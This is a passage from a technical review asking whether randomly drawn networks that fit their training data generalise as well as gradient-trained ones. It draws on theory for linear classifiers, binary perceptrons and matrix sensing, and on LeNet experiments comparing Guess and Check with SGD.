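which is close to √(αλ) when αλ is small. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the typical interpolator has an overlap of about 0.08 and the average of the labelled examples about 0.30. Their test errors are 47% and 38%. If every true direction is equally likely beforehand, no other estimate from the same data has a higher expected overlap in this model.

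For small overlaps, *I*(*x*) is roughly (*x* − *x*\*)²/2, so in 3,000 dimensions fewer than one interpolator in 10^30 is as good as this average.

The table below shows how the test errors depend on signal strength when α = 0.1. The figures for the typical interpolator come from solving Chen and El Alaoui's equations numerically. Their proof may not cover the rows with a strong signal, because the limit on α depends on λ.

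| Signal strength λ | Typical interpolator | Average of labelled examples | True direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 | 40% | 14% | 2% |
| 25 | 20% | 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

When αλ is large, the equations give a typical error of about 1/(αλ). Theisen and colleagues' formula gives the same value as long as λ is much smaller than *d*, so their result holds at high signal. The two papers also differ in their standard for "good". Theisen and colleagues compare the typical interpolator with the worst one, while Chen and El Alaoui compare it with what an efficient algorithm finds. In the third row, a typical interpolator is far better than the worst one but makes thousands of times as many mistakes as the average of the labelled examples. The experiments on digits and clothes are consistent with both papers because they show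 low typical error on tasks with clearly separated classes.

### Gradient descent and a linear program

Chen and El Alaoui ran simulations in 3,000 dimensions with λ = 1 to compare typical interpolators with those that algorithms find. They varied α from 0.01 to 1 and averaged over 20 random training sets for each value. One algorithm was gradient descent on the two-class cross-entropy loss. The other, which they call a linear program, looks for the vector of length at most one that correlates best with the average of the labelled examples while fitting every example. Both algorithms fitted the training data in all runs.

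Both methods came much closer to the true direction than the typical interpolator did, in both data models and at every value of α, because neither adds the large random component that dominates a typical interpolator. With 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, the average of the labelled examples usually fits all of them already, so the linear program hardly has to change it. Gradient descent starting from zero weights takes its first step exactly in the direction of this average, and later steps correct any misclassified examples.

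A result by Montanari, Zhong and Zhou, which Chen and El Alaoui cite, also supports this. In the logistic model, the linear program reaches an overlap proportional to √α, although the proof is for a relaxed version of the problem that tolerates some errors. The typical overlap is at most proportional to α. Reducing the data by a factor of 100 therefore divides the linear program's overlap by 10 and the typical overlap by about 100.

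The gap closes as α grows, because each new example removes some of the remaining directions until all interpolators are close together. Experiments with neural networks show a similar dependence on the amount of data. For the larger values of α in these simulations, the curve for the typical interpolator uses equations that the theorem proves only for small α. A stronger signal also closes the gap eventually, since both errors approach zero, though the gap can widen first, as the table shows.

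### One draw and the average of many

Each interpolator has a random component that lowers its overlap with the truth. This component differs from one draw to the next, so averaging the weights of many draws cancels it and leaves the small shift along each labelled example that all the draws share. For small α, two independent interpolators have an overlap of about 0.64α. The average over infinitely many draws therefore has length √(0.64α), or 0.8√α, and its component along the truth is still 0.8α√λ. Dividing this component by the length gives an overlap with the truth of √(αλ), the same as for the average of the labelled examples.

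With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, one interpolator has a test error of 47%. Averaging ten lowers it to about 42%, and averaging a hundred to about 39%, close to the limit of 38%.

A single draw does poorly even when it does not have to fit the noisy labels perfectly. Chen and El Alaoui also consider the Bayesian posterior, which weights each direction by how probable it makes the data and does not require a perfect fit. In the mixture model, a draw from this posterior has an overlap of αλ/(1 + αλ). In the same example, the overlap is 0.09 and the test error is 46%, so even a draw from the correct posterior is hardly better than guessing, although the posterior mean is the best available estimate.

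If a linear teacher drawn from the prior labels Gaussian inputs without mistakes, the teacher is, given the data, one more random interpolator. A student's overlap with the teacher is therefore the same as its overlap *q* with another student. Averaging many students raises the overlap with the teacher from *q* to √*q*. The probability that two linear classifiers disagree on a new input is the angle between them divided by 180°. If *q* is 0.5, a single student misclassifies 33% of new inputs, and the average of many students misclassifies 25%.

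*Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* calls this average a "central point" and reports that it predicts as well as the Bayes-optimal rule, in which all interpolators vote on each label. According to *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, the error of that rule approaches 0.44/α when α, the number of examples per weight, is large. The classifier that keeps the greatest distance from all training examples has an error of 0.50/α. For *q* close to one, the angle for a single draw is √2 times that for the average, which gives an error of about 0.63/α. With ten examples per weight, the three errors are about 4.4%, 5.0% and 6.3%. More data shrinks the absolute difference between the errors of a single draw and the average, but their ratio stays the same.

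Good predictions from an average over the conditioned prior are therefore weak evidence for the volume hypothesis, which concerns how well a typical single interpolator predicts.

### Binary weights: isolated solutions and rare clusters

When every weight must be +1 or −1, we can also ask how the interpolators are arranged. Physicists have studied this model, the binary perceptron, since the 1980s. Many of their results rely on the replica method, which calculates the average logarithm of the number of solutions by analysing several copies of the system together and extrapolating to zero copies. The method often gives correct results but does not prove them.

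For labels from a binary teacher, the typical test error no longer depends on that method. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the old formula for the overlap between the truth and one posterior draw. With noise-free labels and a uniform prior over binary weights, this posterior is the prior conditioned on fitting the training data. The formula also implies that test error drops suddenly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight, where the number of solutions falls from exponentially many to one, the teacher.

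In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) studied the region below the jump. Replica calculations indicated that typical solutions are isolated, meaning that one must flip a fixed share of all the weights to reach the next solution. Such solutions should be very hard to find, yet several simple algorithms solved the problem quickly. The solutions these algorithms found had many other solutions nearby and a lower test error than typical ones.

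To describe these solutions, the researchers changed the sampling distribution so that a solution's probability increases with the number of other solutions at a chosen distance from it. The logarithm of that number, divided by the number of weights, is the local entropy. They found extremely dense clusters that contain exponentially many solutions but only a vanishing share of the total. The solutions at the centres of these clusters generalised much better than typical ones, and their predicted test error closely matched that of one of the simple algorithms. This agrees with the averaging argument, since a solution surrounded by many others should lie closer to their average.

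Baldassi and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in a multilayer network with binary weights. They trained it on handwritten digits until it made no training errors, and reached a test error as low as 1.25%. They then moved the weights at random through neighbouring settings that still fitted the training data. The solutions they reached this way generalised worse than the one the training algorithm had found.

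#### What mathematicians have proved about the clusters

Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that typical solutions are isolated when the labels are random. Their theorem holds for any fixed ratio of examples to weights at which solutions exist. With *N* weights, all but a share e^(−*c*√*N*) of the solutions have no other solution within δ*N* weight flips, where *c* and δ are positive constants. Previous proofs covered only a symmetric version of the model, in which the weighted sum must stay within a range around zero.

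The exponent is √*N* because a solution only just fits about √*N* of the examples. Flipping a single weight spoils the fit to each of these with a probability that does not shrink as *N* grows, so a given neighbour fits all of them with probability only about e^(−*c*√*N*). Gong and Li also show that solutions with exponentially many others nearby make up an exponentially small share of the total, as the replica calculations had suggested.

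Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that one of these rare clusters exists when the ratio of examples to weights is low. The cluster is connected, and one can move between solutions in it that differ in almost all their weights by flipping one weight at a time. They also gave an algorithm that finds solutions in this cluster in time at most proportional to *N*². *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers any algorithm whose output changes little when the data change slightly. Together with the theorem of Gong and Li, it implies that every such algorithm that reliably solves the problem with Gaussian inputs finds atypical solutions.

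These three results are for random labels, so there is nothing to generalise to. The evidence that the dense clusters have a lower test error comes from replica calculations and numerical experiments with a teacher. Still, the proofs give a clear counterexample to the idea that efficient algorithms must find typical solutions.

#### How the result depends on the model

Whether typical solutions are isolated depends on how one defines a good fit. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, allow some training errors and give each weight setting a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes. By their replica calculation, typical settings remain isolated however weak this penalty is, because it jumps when an example crosses the boundary between the classes. Isolation can disappear if the penalty instead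 grows smoothly from zero with the size of each mistake. They also find wide regions of weight settings that make a few training errors but still generalise well, including at ratios where finding an exact fit is computationally hard.

Wide regions can have an advantage even when solutions are not isolated. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) studied a perceptron with continuous weights that counts an example as fitted even if it is slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. The solutions they examined always had many others around them at any distance. Rare, unusually wide regions still existed, and common training algorithms tended to end up in them. The solutions in these regions generalised much better.

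Researchers cannot compute the local entropy exactly in deep networks. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, used two training methods that approximately maximise it, and both gave lower test error than ordinary SGD on image classification. This supports a link between wide regions and generalisation in realistic networks. But the study compares networks found by different algorithms, not random draws from the conditioned prior.

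## Matrix factorisation: opposite effects of width and depth

A product of several weight matrices is about the simplest model for studying how width and depth affect random interpolators, since a linear classifier has only one layer of weights. Alexander and colleagues proved two theorems about Guess and Check in this model. As the product gets wider, a random interpolator becomes no better than an untrained network on the part of the problem that the data do not determine. As it gets deeper, a random interpolator becomes nearly perfect if the target is simple in a particular way.

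### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

The task is to recover an unknown matrix *W*\* from *n* numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries,

$$
y_i = \langle A_i, W^* \rangle = \sum_{a,b} (A_i)_{ab}\, W^*_{ab} ,
$$

where the learner knows the weights *A*ᵢ. This is called matrix sensing. To treat it as a learning problem, take the matrices *A*ᵢ as training inputs and the numbers *y*ᵢ as their labels. A new input is another matrix *A*, and its correct label is ⟨*A*, *W*\*⟩.

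In most of the experiments, *W*\* is a 5 × 5 matrix and there are 15 measurements. With 25 unknown entries, infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and a learner can recover *W*\* only because *W*\* has low rank. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so its entry in row *a* and column *b* is *u*ₐ*v*_*b*. Nine numbers are enough to specify a 5 × 5 matrix of this kind. Fifteen measurements can therefore determine it, but only if the learner is biased towards matrices of low rank.

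Every exact fit gives the right answer on the 15 measured directions and their combinations, so Alexander and colleagues measure error only on the rest. They take ten matrices of length one (length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries), at right angles to one another and to all the training inputs. The generalisation loss is the squared error averaged over these ten matrices.

The learner is a network with *d* weight matrices,

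$$
W = W_d\, \sigma\big(W_{d-1}\, \sigma(\cdots \sigma(W_1))\big) ,
$$

where σ is the activation function. If σ leaves its input unchanged, *W* is simply the product of the weight matrices. The width *k* is the inner dimension of the product. It is at least five, so a linear network can produce any 5 × 5 matrix and low rank is not built in. The prior draws all weights independently from a symmetric distribution and divides them by the square root of the number of columns, as common initialisation schemes do. Guess and Check accepts a draw when its mean squared error on the measurements is below a threshold τ.

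### Why a wide product learns nothing about unmeasured directions

With two linear layers, *W* is a sum of *k* random rank-one matrices, one for each hidden unit. Each term is as simple as the target, but the sum of many terms is not. By the central limit theorem, the entries of *W* approach independent Gaussians as *k* grows.

Some dependence remains at any finite width. Two entries in the same row share the weights of the last layer, so if one is unusually large, the other is more likely to be large too. With Gaussian weights, the correlation between their squares is 1/(*k* + 3), which is 1/8 at width 5 and about 1/500 at width 500.

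The proof for deeper networks uses the infinite-width limit. Column *b* of *W* is the network's output for an input with a 1 in position *b* and zeros elsewhere, and any two of these inputs are at right angles. The theorem assumes that the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−*z*) = −σ(*z*), as is true of tanh and of linear networks. If the values *u* and *v* that enter a layer for two different inputs are independent, then

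$$
\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)]\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma(v)] = 0 .
$$

The covariance starts at zero and stays zero through every layer, so in the limit *W* is a matrix of independent Gaussians with equal variance.

The components of such a matrix along perpendicular directions are also independent. The training loss depends only on the measured directions and the generalisation loss only on the others, so for any level ε,

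$$
P\big(\text{generalisation loss} < \varepsilon \,\big|\, \text{training loss} < \tau\big) \;-\; P\big(\text{generalisation loss} < \varepsilon\big) \;\longrightarrow\; 0 .
$$

For example, if a linear network has standard Gaussian weights before scaling and the 5 × 5 target has length one, each entry of *W* has variance 0.2. In a typical unmeasured direction, this variance contributes 0.2 to the average squared error, and the target contributes another 0.04 because its squared length of one is spread over 25 directions. A random interpolator therefore has an average generalisation loss of about 0.24, the same as a network drawn without looking at the data. Predicting zero in every unmeasured direction would give a loss of 0.04.

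For Gaussian weights, the theorem also covers finite widths. The probability that *W* lies in any given convex set differs from its limit by at most *c*/√*k*, where *c* does not depend on the width. A low training loss and a low generalisation loss each define a convex set, so Guess and Check can beat chance by at most

$$
\frac{2c/\sqrt{k}}{P_\infty(\text{fit}) - c/\sqrt{k}} ,
$$

where *P*_∞(fit) is the probability of fitting at infinite width. The advantage shrinks as 1/√*k*, but the bound has no force until √*k* is several times *c*/*P*_∞(fit). If *c* were 1 and one draw in a million fitted the data, this would take a width of trillions. In the experiments, the effect appears at widths that a single graphics card can handle.

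### Gradient descent on the same problem

*Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) proves that gradient descent on two linear layers succeeds at any width, assuming that the measurements have the restricted isometry property. This means that for every low-rank matrix, the sum of its squared measurements is within a factor 1 ± δ of its squared length, so a large low-rank matrix cannot have measurements that are all close to zero. Random Gaussian measurements have this property once there are enough of them, and the number required depends on the size and rank of the target but not on the width.

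Under this assumption, gradient descent from very small random weights gets close to *W*\* with high probability. The remaining error is at most proportional to the initial weight scale to the power 3/5, so smaller initial weights lower this limit. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues acknowledge that other solutions with zero training loss may have arbitrarily large test error. Earlier work they cite suggests that gradient descent avoids these because, when it starts near zero, its first steps mainly amplify the strongest directions in the data, which favours solutions of low rank.

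Alexander and colleagues describe these results together as the first canonical case in which Guess and Check is provably inferior to gradient descent. But the two results use different weight distributions. The width theorem keeps the weight scale fixed as the network widens, whereas the gradient descent guarantee needs a variance that shrinks at least as fast as *k*^(−13.5). The width experiments have a similar mismatch, since gradient descent started from weights a thousand times smaller than a standard initialisation and Guess and Check used ordinary ones.

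The mismatch matters because a Gaussian prior with tiny weights also favours low rank. Its density falls as the sum of the squared weights grows. If the weight scale goes to zero at a fixed width, the conditioned prior concentrates on the interpolators with the smallest layer-weighted sum. For a product of two matrices, the smallest such sum that gives a particular *W* is proportional to the nuclear norm of *W*, the sum of its singular values. (The singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.) Minimising the nuclear norm is a standard way to find a low-rank matrix, and it recovers *W*\* if there are enough suitable measurements.

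Guess and Check would therefore probably generalise well if it drew weights from gradient descent's initialisation distribution, although it would almost never find a fit. The comparison shows that gradient descent from tiny weights beats random sampling at an ordinary weight scale, but not that it beats sampling from its own initialisation distribution conditioned on low training loss.

### Why a long product is nearly rank one

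A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and in a long product these differences compound. Eventually one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, give a formula for the typical growth rate of each singular value. For square Gaussian matrices of width *k*, the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks by a factor of about e^(−*g*) per layer, where

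$$
g = \tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{k}{2}\big) - \psi\big(\tfrac{k-1}{2}\big)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{2k}
$$

and ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This factor is e^(−0.14), or 0.87, at width 5 and e^(−0.01), or 0.99, at width 50. Shrinking the ratio to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 33 layers at width 5 and about 450 at width 50. What counts is therefore depth relative to width.

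The depth theorem covers linear networks and a target of rank one and length one. It assumes the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank up to two. The weights are Gaussian, and each draw is rescaled so that the product *W* also has length one. For any threshold τ, the theorem then gives

$$
P\big(\text{generalisation loss} \ge C\tau \,\big|\, \text{training loss} < \tau\big) = O(1/d) ,
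$$

where *C* depends only on δ. If a very deep random network fits the measurements closely, it is therefore almost certainly close to the target in the unmeasured directions too.

The proof first shows that *W* is almost always near a matrix of rank one. The middle *d* − 2 matrices are square, and by the results of Hanin and Paouris their product is extremely close to rank one except with exponentially small probability. *W* may still not be near rank one if the first and last matrices nearly cancel the product's dominant direction. The probability that a random direction has an overlap below 1/*d* with a given one is of order 1/*d*, which gives the rate in the theorem. With an exponentially small cut-off instead of 1/*d*, the same argument would give an exponentially small probability of failure, so the stated rate is probably pessimistic.

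Next, suppose *W* is near rank one and fits the data. Then *W* − *W*\* is near a rank-two matrix and has only small measurements, so it must be small by the restricted isometry property.

The last step is to show that fitting the data does not become ever rarer as depth grows. The rescaled product is near a random matrix of rank one and length one, and the Gaussian prior favours no such matrix over any other. A finite number *M* of small regions covers them all, so the region around *W*\* has a probability of at least about 1/*M* at any large depth. Dividing the two probabilities gives

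$$
P(\text{bad} \mid \text{fit}) \;\le\; \frac{P(W \text{ not near rank one})}{P(\text{fit})} \;=\; \frac{O(1/d)}{\text{constant}} .
$$

Depth thus produces a simplicity bias, and the theorem chooses a target that is simple in exactly this sense.

### Experiments with small matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on rank-one 5 × 5 targets with 15 random measurements. They used linear, tanh and leaky ReLU networks and ran eight trials for each setting. In each trial, they averaged the generalisation loss over all draws that fitted the data.

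The width experiments used two-layer networks. Guess and Check made 100 million draws and accepted the networks with a training loss below 0.02. As width grew, the accepted networks' generalisation loss rose to that of a network drawn at random without regard to the data. Gradient descent generalised well at every width, though less well with leaky ReLU than with the other two activation functions.

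In the depth experiments, the researchers fixed the width at five and varied the depth from two to ten. They rescaled the products as in the theorem, made a billion draws, and lowered the threshold to 0.0035. Guess and Check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. It improved well before the limit described by the theorem, since after ten layers the ratio of the second singular value to the first has shrunk only to about a quarter of its starting value.

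Both trends also appeared with weights drawn from a uniform distribution and when each measurement revealed a single entry of the matrix. The depth trend held without rescaling too. Ordinary ReLU networks could not be tested because they set so many entries to zero that too few draws fitted the data.

The trends were the same in experiments with rank-two targets and 22 measurements, but gradient descent did somewhat worse at greater depths. It found matrices with a lower effective rank than the target, which could still fit so few measurements. A stronger preference for low rank therefore does not always help, even for gradient descent.

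### How far the theorems reach

The width theorem fixes the threshold τ before the width grows, so Guess and Check could still generalise at every width if τ were made small enough for that width. Alexander and colleagues rule this out in a special case with two linear layers, Gaussian weights, square matrices and a target whose entries are all zero. In this case, the advantage over chance vanishes as width grows, however small the threshold. The proof is harder because the probability of fitting and the probability of both fitting and generalising can be arbitrarily small, so even a small absolute error in each can cause a large error in their ratio.

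A rough calculation suggests that rescaling does not explain the contrast between width and depth, even though only the depth theorem rescales the product to length one. An infinitely wide product, rescaled to length one, points in a uniformly random direction in 25 dimensions. If it fits 15 measurements of a target that also has length one, its unmeasured part must be as long as the target's, with a squared length of about 0.4, but the direction of that part remains random. The average generalisation loss is then 2 × 0.4/10 = 0.08, which is better than 0.24 but still twice the loss from predicting zero.

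In deep networks, rescaling greatly affects how easily Guess and Check finds a fit. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) note in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* that in a large linear network with one output, the logarithm of the product's squared length is approximately Gaussian, with mean −*r*/2 and variance *r*, where *r* is depth divided by width. At *r* = 10, the median squared length is less than 1% of the average, so most draws are far too small to fit a target of length one.

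The choice of target matters more. Suppose *W*\* has two equal singular values and there are enough measurements to distinguish it from every rank-one matrix. As depth grows, almost all of the prior mass moves towards matrices that cannot fit, so the probability of fitting goes to zero and the last step of the proof fails. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that depth helps when the target has the structure that depth favours, not that it helps in general.

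Nor do the theorems locate the boundary between "wide" and "deep". Using *The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian* (Li and Woodruff, 2021), Alexander and colleagues show that a product of *d* Gaussian matrices with a final size of *m* × *m*′ differs from a matrix of independent Gaussians by at most

$$
C'\,(d-1)\,\sqrt{\frac{m\,m'}{k}}
$$

in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. For 5 × 5 matrices, this is small only if the width is much larger than 25*d*². The near-rank-one argument needs a depth much larger than the width. A network with 100 layers of 1,000 units satisfies neither condition.

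### Depth, width and data in one number

Hanin and Zlokapa solved a related model exactly for any depth, width and amount of data. Their network is also a product of Gaussian matrices, but it has a single output, so the product is a row of numbers θ and the prediction for an input *x* is θ · *x*. They condition the prior on an exact fit to *P* examples, where *P* is smaller than the number of entries in *x*.

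The training data determine the part of θ that lies in the directions they span. The rest of θ points in a uniformly random direction, because the prior is the same in every direction and the data do not constrain this part. Conditioning can change only the length of this part, and in a network with no hidden layers even the length is independent of the data. Hidden layers give both parts of θ a common random scale, so if the part the data determine is longer than expected, the rest is likely to be longer too.

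When the number *L* of hidden layers and the number of examples are both large, but much smaller than the width *N*, the strength of this effect depends only on the effective depth

$$
\lambda = \frac{L\,P}{N} .
$$

Doubling the number of examples therefore has the same effect on the unmeasured part as doubling the number of layers, and doubling the width cancels either change. The width theorem lets the width grow while the number of measurements stays fixed, so a network that counts as wide for ten examples may not for ten thousand.

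Suppose that the true weight vector has a squared length of 4, while the prior expects 1. Solving Hanin and Zlokapa's equation gives the squared length that the network infers for the whole vector from the measured part:

| Effective depth λ | Inferred squared length | Relative error of a random interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 6.22 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 7.55 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 7.95 |

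The last column gives the squared error on unmeasured directions, which would be 4 if the unmeasured part of θ were set to zero. The error rises with effective depth, even though the network's estimate of the length improves. The estimated unmeasured part has the right length but a random direction, so its whole squared length is added to the error. If the true squared length were 0.25, greater depth would reduce the error from 1.25 towards 0.5, but setting the unmeasured part to zero would still be better.

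Hanin and Zlokapa call the predictions at infinite effective depth optimal, meaning that these predictions match those of the prior that makes the training labels most probable. They have the right spread around their mean, but a single draw is not accurate. Averaging many draws would remove the random part, as it did for linear classifiers.

Depth does not lead to perfect generalisation here because the product has only one row. A single row always has rank one, so being near rank one does not restrict it. In matrix sensing with several rows, low rank links the unmeasured entries to the measured ones, so fitting the measurements determines directions as well as lengths.

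### Why ordinary wide networks can still learn

The width theorem concerns test directions at right angles to all the training data, which is an unusually hard test. In the 5 × 5 problem, a new random measurement matrix would on average have 60% of its squared length in the span of the 15 training inputs. An interpolator makes errors only on the remaining 40%. For a new input of length one, the expected squared error of an infinitely wide linear network is therefore about 0.4 × 0.24, or 0.10, compared with 0.24 for a network that ignores the data.

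Photographs resemble one another much more than random matrices do, and so do handwritten digits. In the Gaussian-process limit, a network's outputs on such images are therefore generally correlated, so conditioning on low training loss changes the predictions for new images. The assumption of an odd activation function also matters, because wide ReLU networks have correlated outputs even for orthogonal inputs.

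But correlation alone does not guarantee good generalisation. In the two-layer leaky ReLU networks used in the experiments, entries in the same row of *W* have a correlation of about 0.2 at infinite width, so conditioning makes the unmeasured entries more like the others in their row. The targets were products of random Gaussian vectors, and the entries of these products have no tendency to resemble others in their row. Wide leaky ReLU networks did no better than chance on them. The same kind of correlation can help on images, where similar inputs often share a label. The width theorem is therefore compatible with the evidence from Valle Pérez and colleagues that very wide random networks can generalise on handwritten digits.

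## Experiments that draw networks at random until one fits

The matrix experiments used artificial targets, but Chiang and colleagues had already tried Guess and Check on real images with an ordinary image network. Peleg and Hein later repeated that experiment with better initial weights for SGD. The two groups reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they compared random networks with SGD in different ways.

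### Guess and Check on small image tasks

*Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides of a talk on a paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which used LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998 with more than 10,000 weights. The network had to tell apart two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. Guess and Check drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network fitted all of these images. The researchers found that LeNet can fit its training images perfectly and still mislabel 10,000 test images, so very bad interpolators exist here too.

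The random interpolators did much better than linear classifiers and, among networks with similar normalised losses, about as well as networks trained with SGD. The raw loss depends on weight scale, so the researchers rescaled each layer's weights to a fixed length before computing the training loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and compared random and SGD networks within each bin. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most random interpolators have high normalised losses. Test accuracy improved as the normalised loss fell, even though every network labelled all the training images correctly.

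If the accuracies match within every loss bin, SGD's advantage comes entirely from reaching low-loss bins that random draws seldom reach. Reaching those bins is itself an implicit bias, and a typical network that fits the training data, drawn without regard to bins, would still be less accurate than one trained with SGD.

Guess and Check is too slow for larger training sets and more classes, so the researchers used two other gradient-free methods in those cases. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, which supports the claim by Chiang and colleagues that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. But both methods move step by step through the space of weights, so, like SGD, they may favour some interpolators over others. According to the slides, these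 experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

### The cost of guessing

A function that labels images by coin flips fits 32 of them with probability 2^(−32), or about 2 × 10^(−10). At a million guesses per second, finding one fit would take 72 minutes on average. Fitting 64 images would take nearly 600,000 years. With ten classes, the probability of fitting *n* images by chance is 10^(−*n*), so ten images would need more guesses than 32 images from two classes.

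Once random networks that fit the training data begin to generalise, finding one takes fewer guesses than matching the labels with coin flips. Each additional example rules out only the fitting networks that mislabel it, so the expected number of guesses grows by a factor of about one over the accuracy of those networks. At 83% accuracy, this factor is 1.2, compared with 2 for coin flips. Going from 16 to 32 examples then takes about 20 times as many guesses, compared with 65,536 times as many for coin flips.

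Peleg and Hein could therefore repeat some of their experiments with 128 images of zeros and sevens, an easy pair of digits. Labelling that many images correctly by coin flip would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts. Their main experiments used up to 32 images for MNIST and up to 24 for CIFAR-10, whose classes are harder to tell apart.

### SGD with smaller initial weights

Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens. They ran SGD for 60 passes through the data with a fixed learning rate and batches of two images, without common aids to generalisation such as weight decay. Almost all the SGD networks finished with no training errors, and they discarded the rest. They tested every remaining network on all 2,008 zeros and sevens in the MNIST test set.

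SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy when it started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, and random interpolators averaged 82.8%. The researchers then switched to Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that gives smaller weights to units with more inputs. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% while that of the random interpolators hardly changed, so SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as random sampling. The random interpolators were expected to change little because ReLU networks are scale invariant, though the invariance may be only approximate here because these networks have biases.

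The results were similar with 4 and 32 training images, for threes against fives, and for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

#### Why large initial weights stop SGD early

Kaiming initialisation gives the weights of a unit with *k* inputs a variance of 2/*k*. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, so weights drawn from it are typically √(*k*/6) times as large. Units in the five layers of the full-size LeNet have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs. Ignoring biases, the five factors multiply, so the uniform distribution makes the network's outputs about 1,100 times as large as Kaiming initialisation does.

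This makes a big difference to the gradient. Let *m* again be the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to *m* is

$$
-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .
$$

If *m* is 0.1, the derivative is −0.48, so SGD still pushes *m* up even though the label is already correct. If all outputs are 1,100 times as large, *m* is 110 and the derivative is about −10^(−48). SGD then does almost nothing except correct the images that the network mislabels.

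Peleg and Hein measured the gradients during training. They found that with the large initial weights, SGD effectively stopped early and left the decision boundary, where the two classes have equal scores, close to the training images. With smaller initial weights, SGD kept moving the boundary away from the images after the network classified them all correctly.

Networks trained with SGD for only one pass through the data from Kaiming initialisation had normalised losses similar to those of random interpolators, but higher test accuracy, both on average and within each bin. SGD's advantage in this task therefore does not come only from reaching lower normalised losses.

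In the matrix experiments, gradient descent started from much smaller weights than Guess and Check drew, which made the comparison less fair. This problem is minor here because fitting means zero training error, and the scale of the weights has little effect on how random ReLU networks classify. It would matter more if fitting meant getting the ordinary loss below a strict threshold. A Kaiming prior conditioned on very low loss would favour networks that separate the classes by a wide margin without large weights. The trend Chiang and colleagues found across bins suggests that such networks would generalise better than the ones Guess and Check accepts, but they are much harder to find by guessing.

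#### Starting SGD from a random interpolator

In another test, Peleg and Hein used Guess and Check to find 500 LeNets that fitted the 16 digits, this time drawing the weights from the Kaiming distribution. The networks' average test accuracy was 82.5%. Peleg and Hein then trained each network with SGD, which could keep changing the weights because a network with no training errors still has a positive loss. Almost all the networks improved, and their average test accuracy rose to 95%.

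When SGD started from networks drawn from the prior conditioned on zero training error, the final networks had about the same losses and accuracies as networks it had trained from ordinary random weights. If SGD sampled from that conditioned prior, the average should have stayed near 82.5%.

Peleg and Hein conclude that networks that generalise as well as SGD's occupy only a small part of the volume of interpolators. The volume hypothesis can still be partly right, since a typical interpolator of 16 examples labels about 83% of new digits correctly, and LeNet can do far worse. The hypothesis fails here only to the extent that it doesn't explain the remaining gain from 83% to 96%.

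#### Memorisation in larger experiments

SGD is sensitive to the initial weights on larger training sets too. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. The networks were wide enough to reach perfect training accuracy every time. In networks with sine units, increasing the scale of the first layer's initial weights lowered test accuracy to chance.

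To explain this, the researchers compare the hidden-layer values for two different inputs *x* and *x*′. If the first layer has Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ and its units have random phases, the average inner product of these values is proportional to

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2}\right) .
$$

For two inputs at distance 1, the exponential is 0.61 when σ is 1 and less than 0.00001 when σ is 5. Large initial weights also barely change during training, because the gradients are small in comparison. The network therefore learns mostly by adjusting its last layer, while the hidden values stay nearly fixed. If these values are almost at right angles for different images, correcting the output for one training image barely changes the output for any other image, including new ones.

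With sine units, scale also changes the prior, as it does with tanh units in the chaotic regime, so random interpolators would probably generalise badly too. The result for ReLU networks is more relevant to Peleg and Hein's experiment, because scale hardly affects random draws there. With ReLU networks, test accuracy still fell as the initial weights grew, though not to chance. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the loss function.

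Suppose there are ten classes. If the scores are all close to zero, the network gives each class a probability of about 10%. Every training image of a cat then pushes the cat score up and the other nine scores down by equal amounts, so the cats reinforce one another. If the scores are huge, images that the network already classifies correctly don't push on any score. Each misclassified cat pushes down only the class the network chose for it, so different cats may push in different directions. The researchers propose to counteract this by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature, which grows with the scale of the network.

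### Two ways to normalise the loss

Chiang and colleagues also report that wider random networks generalise better. Peleg and Hein found the opposite when they changed how they normalised the loss.

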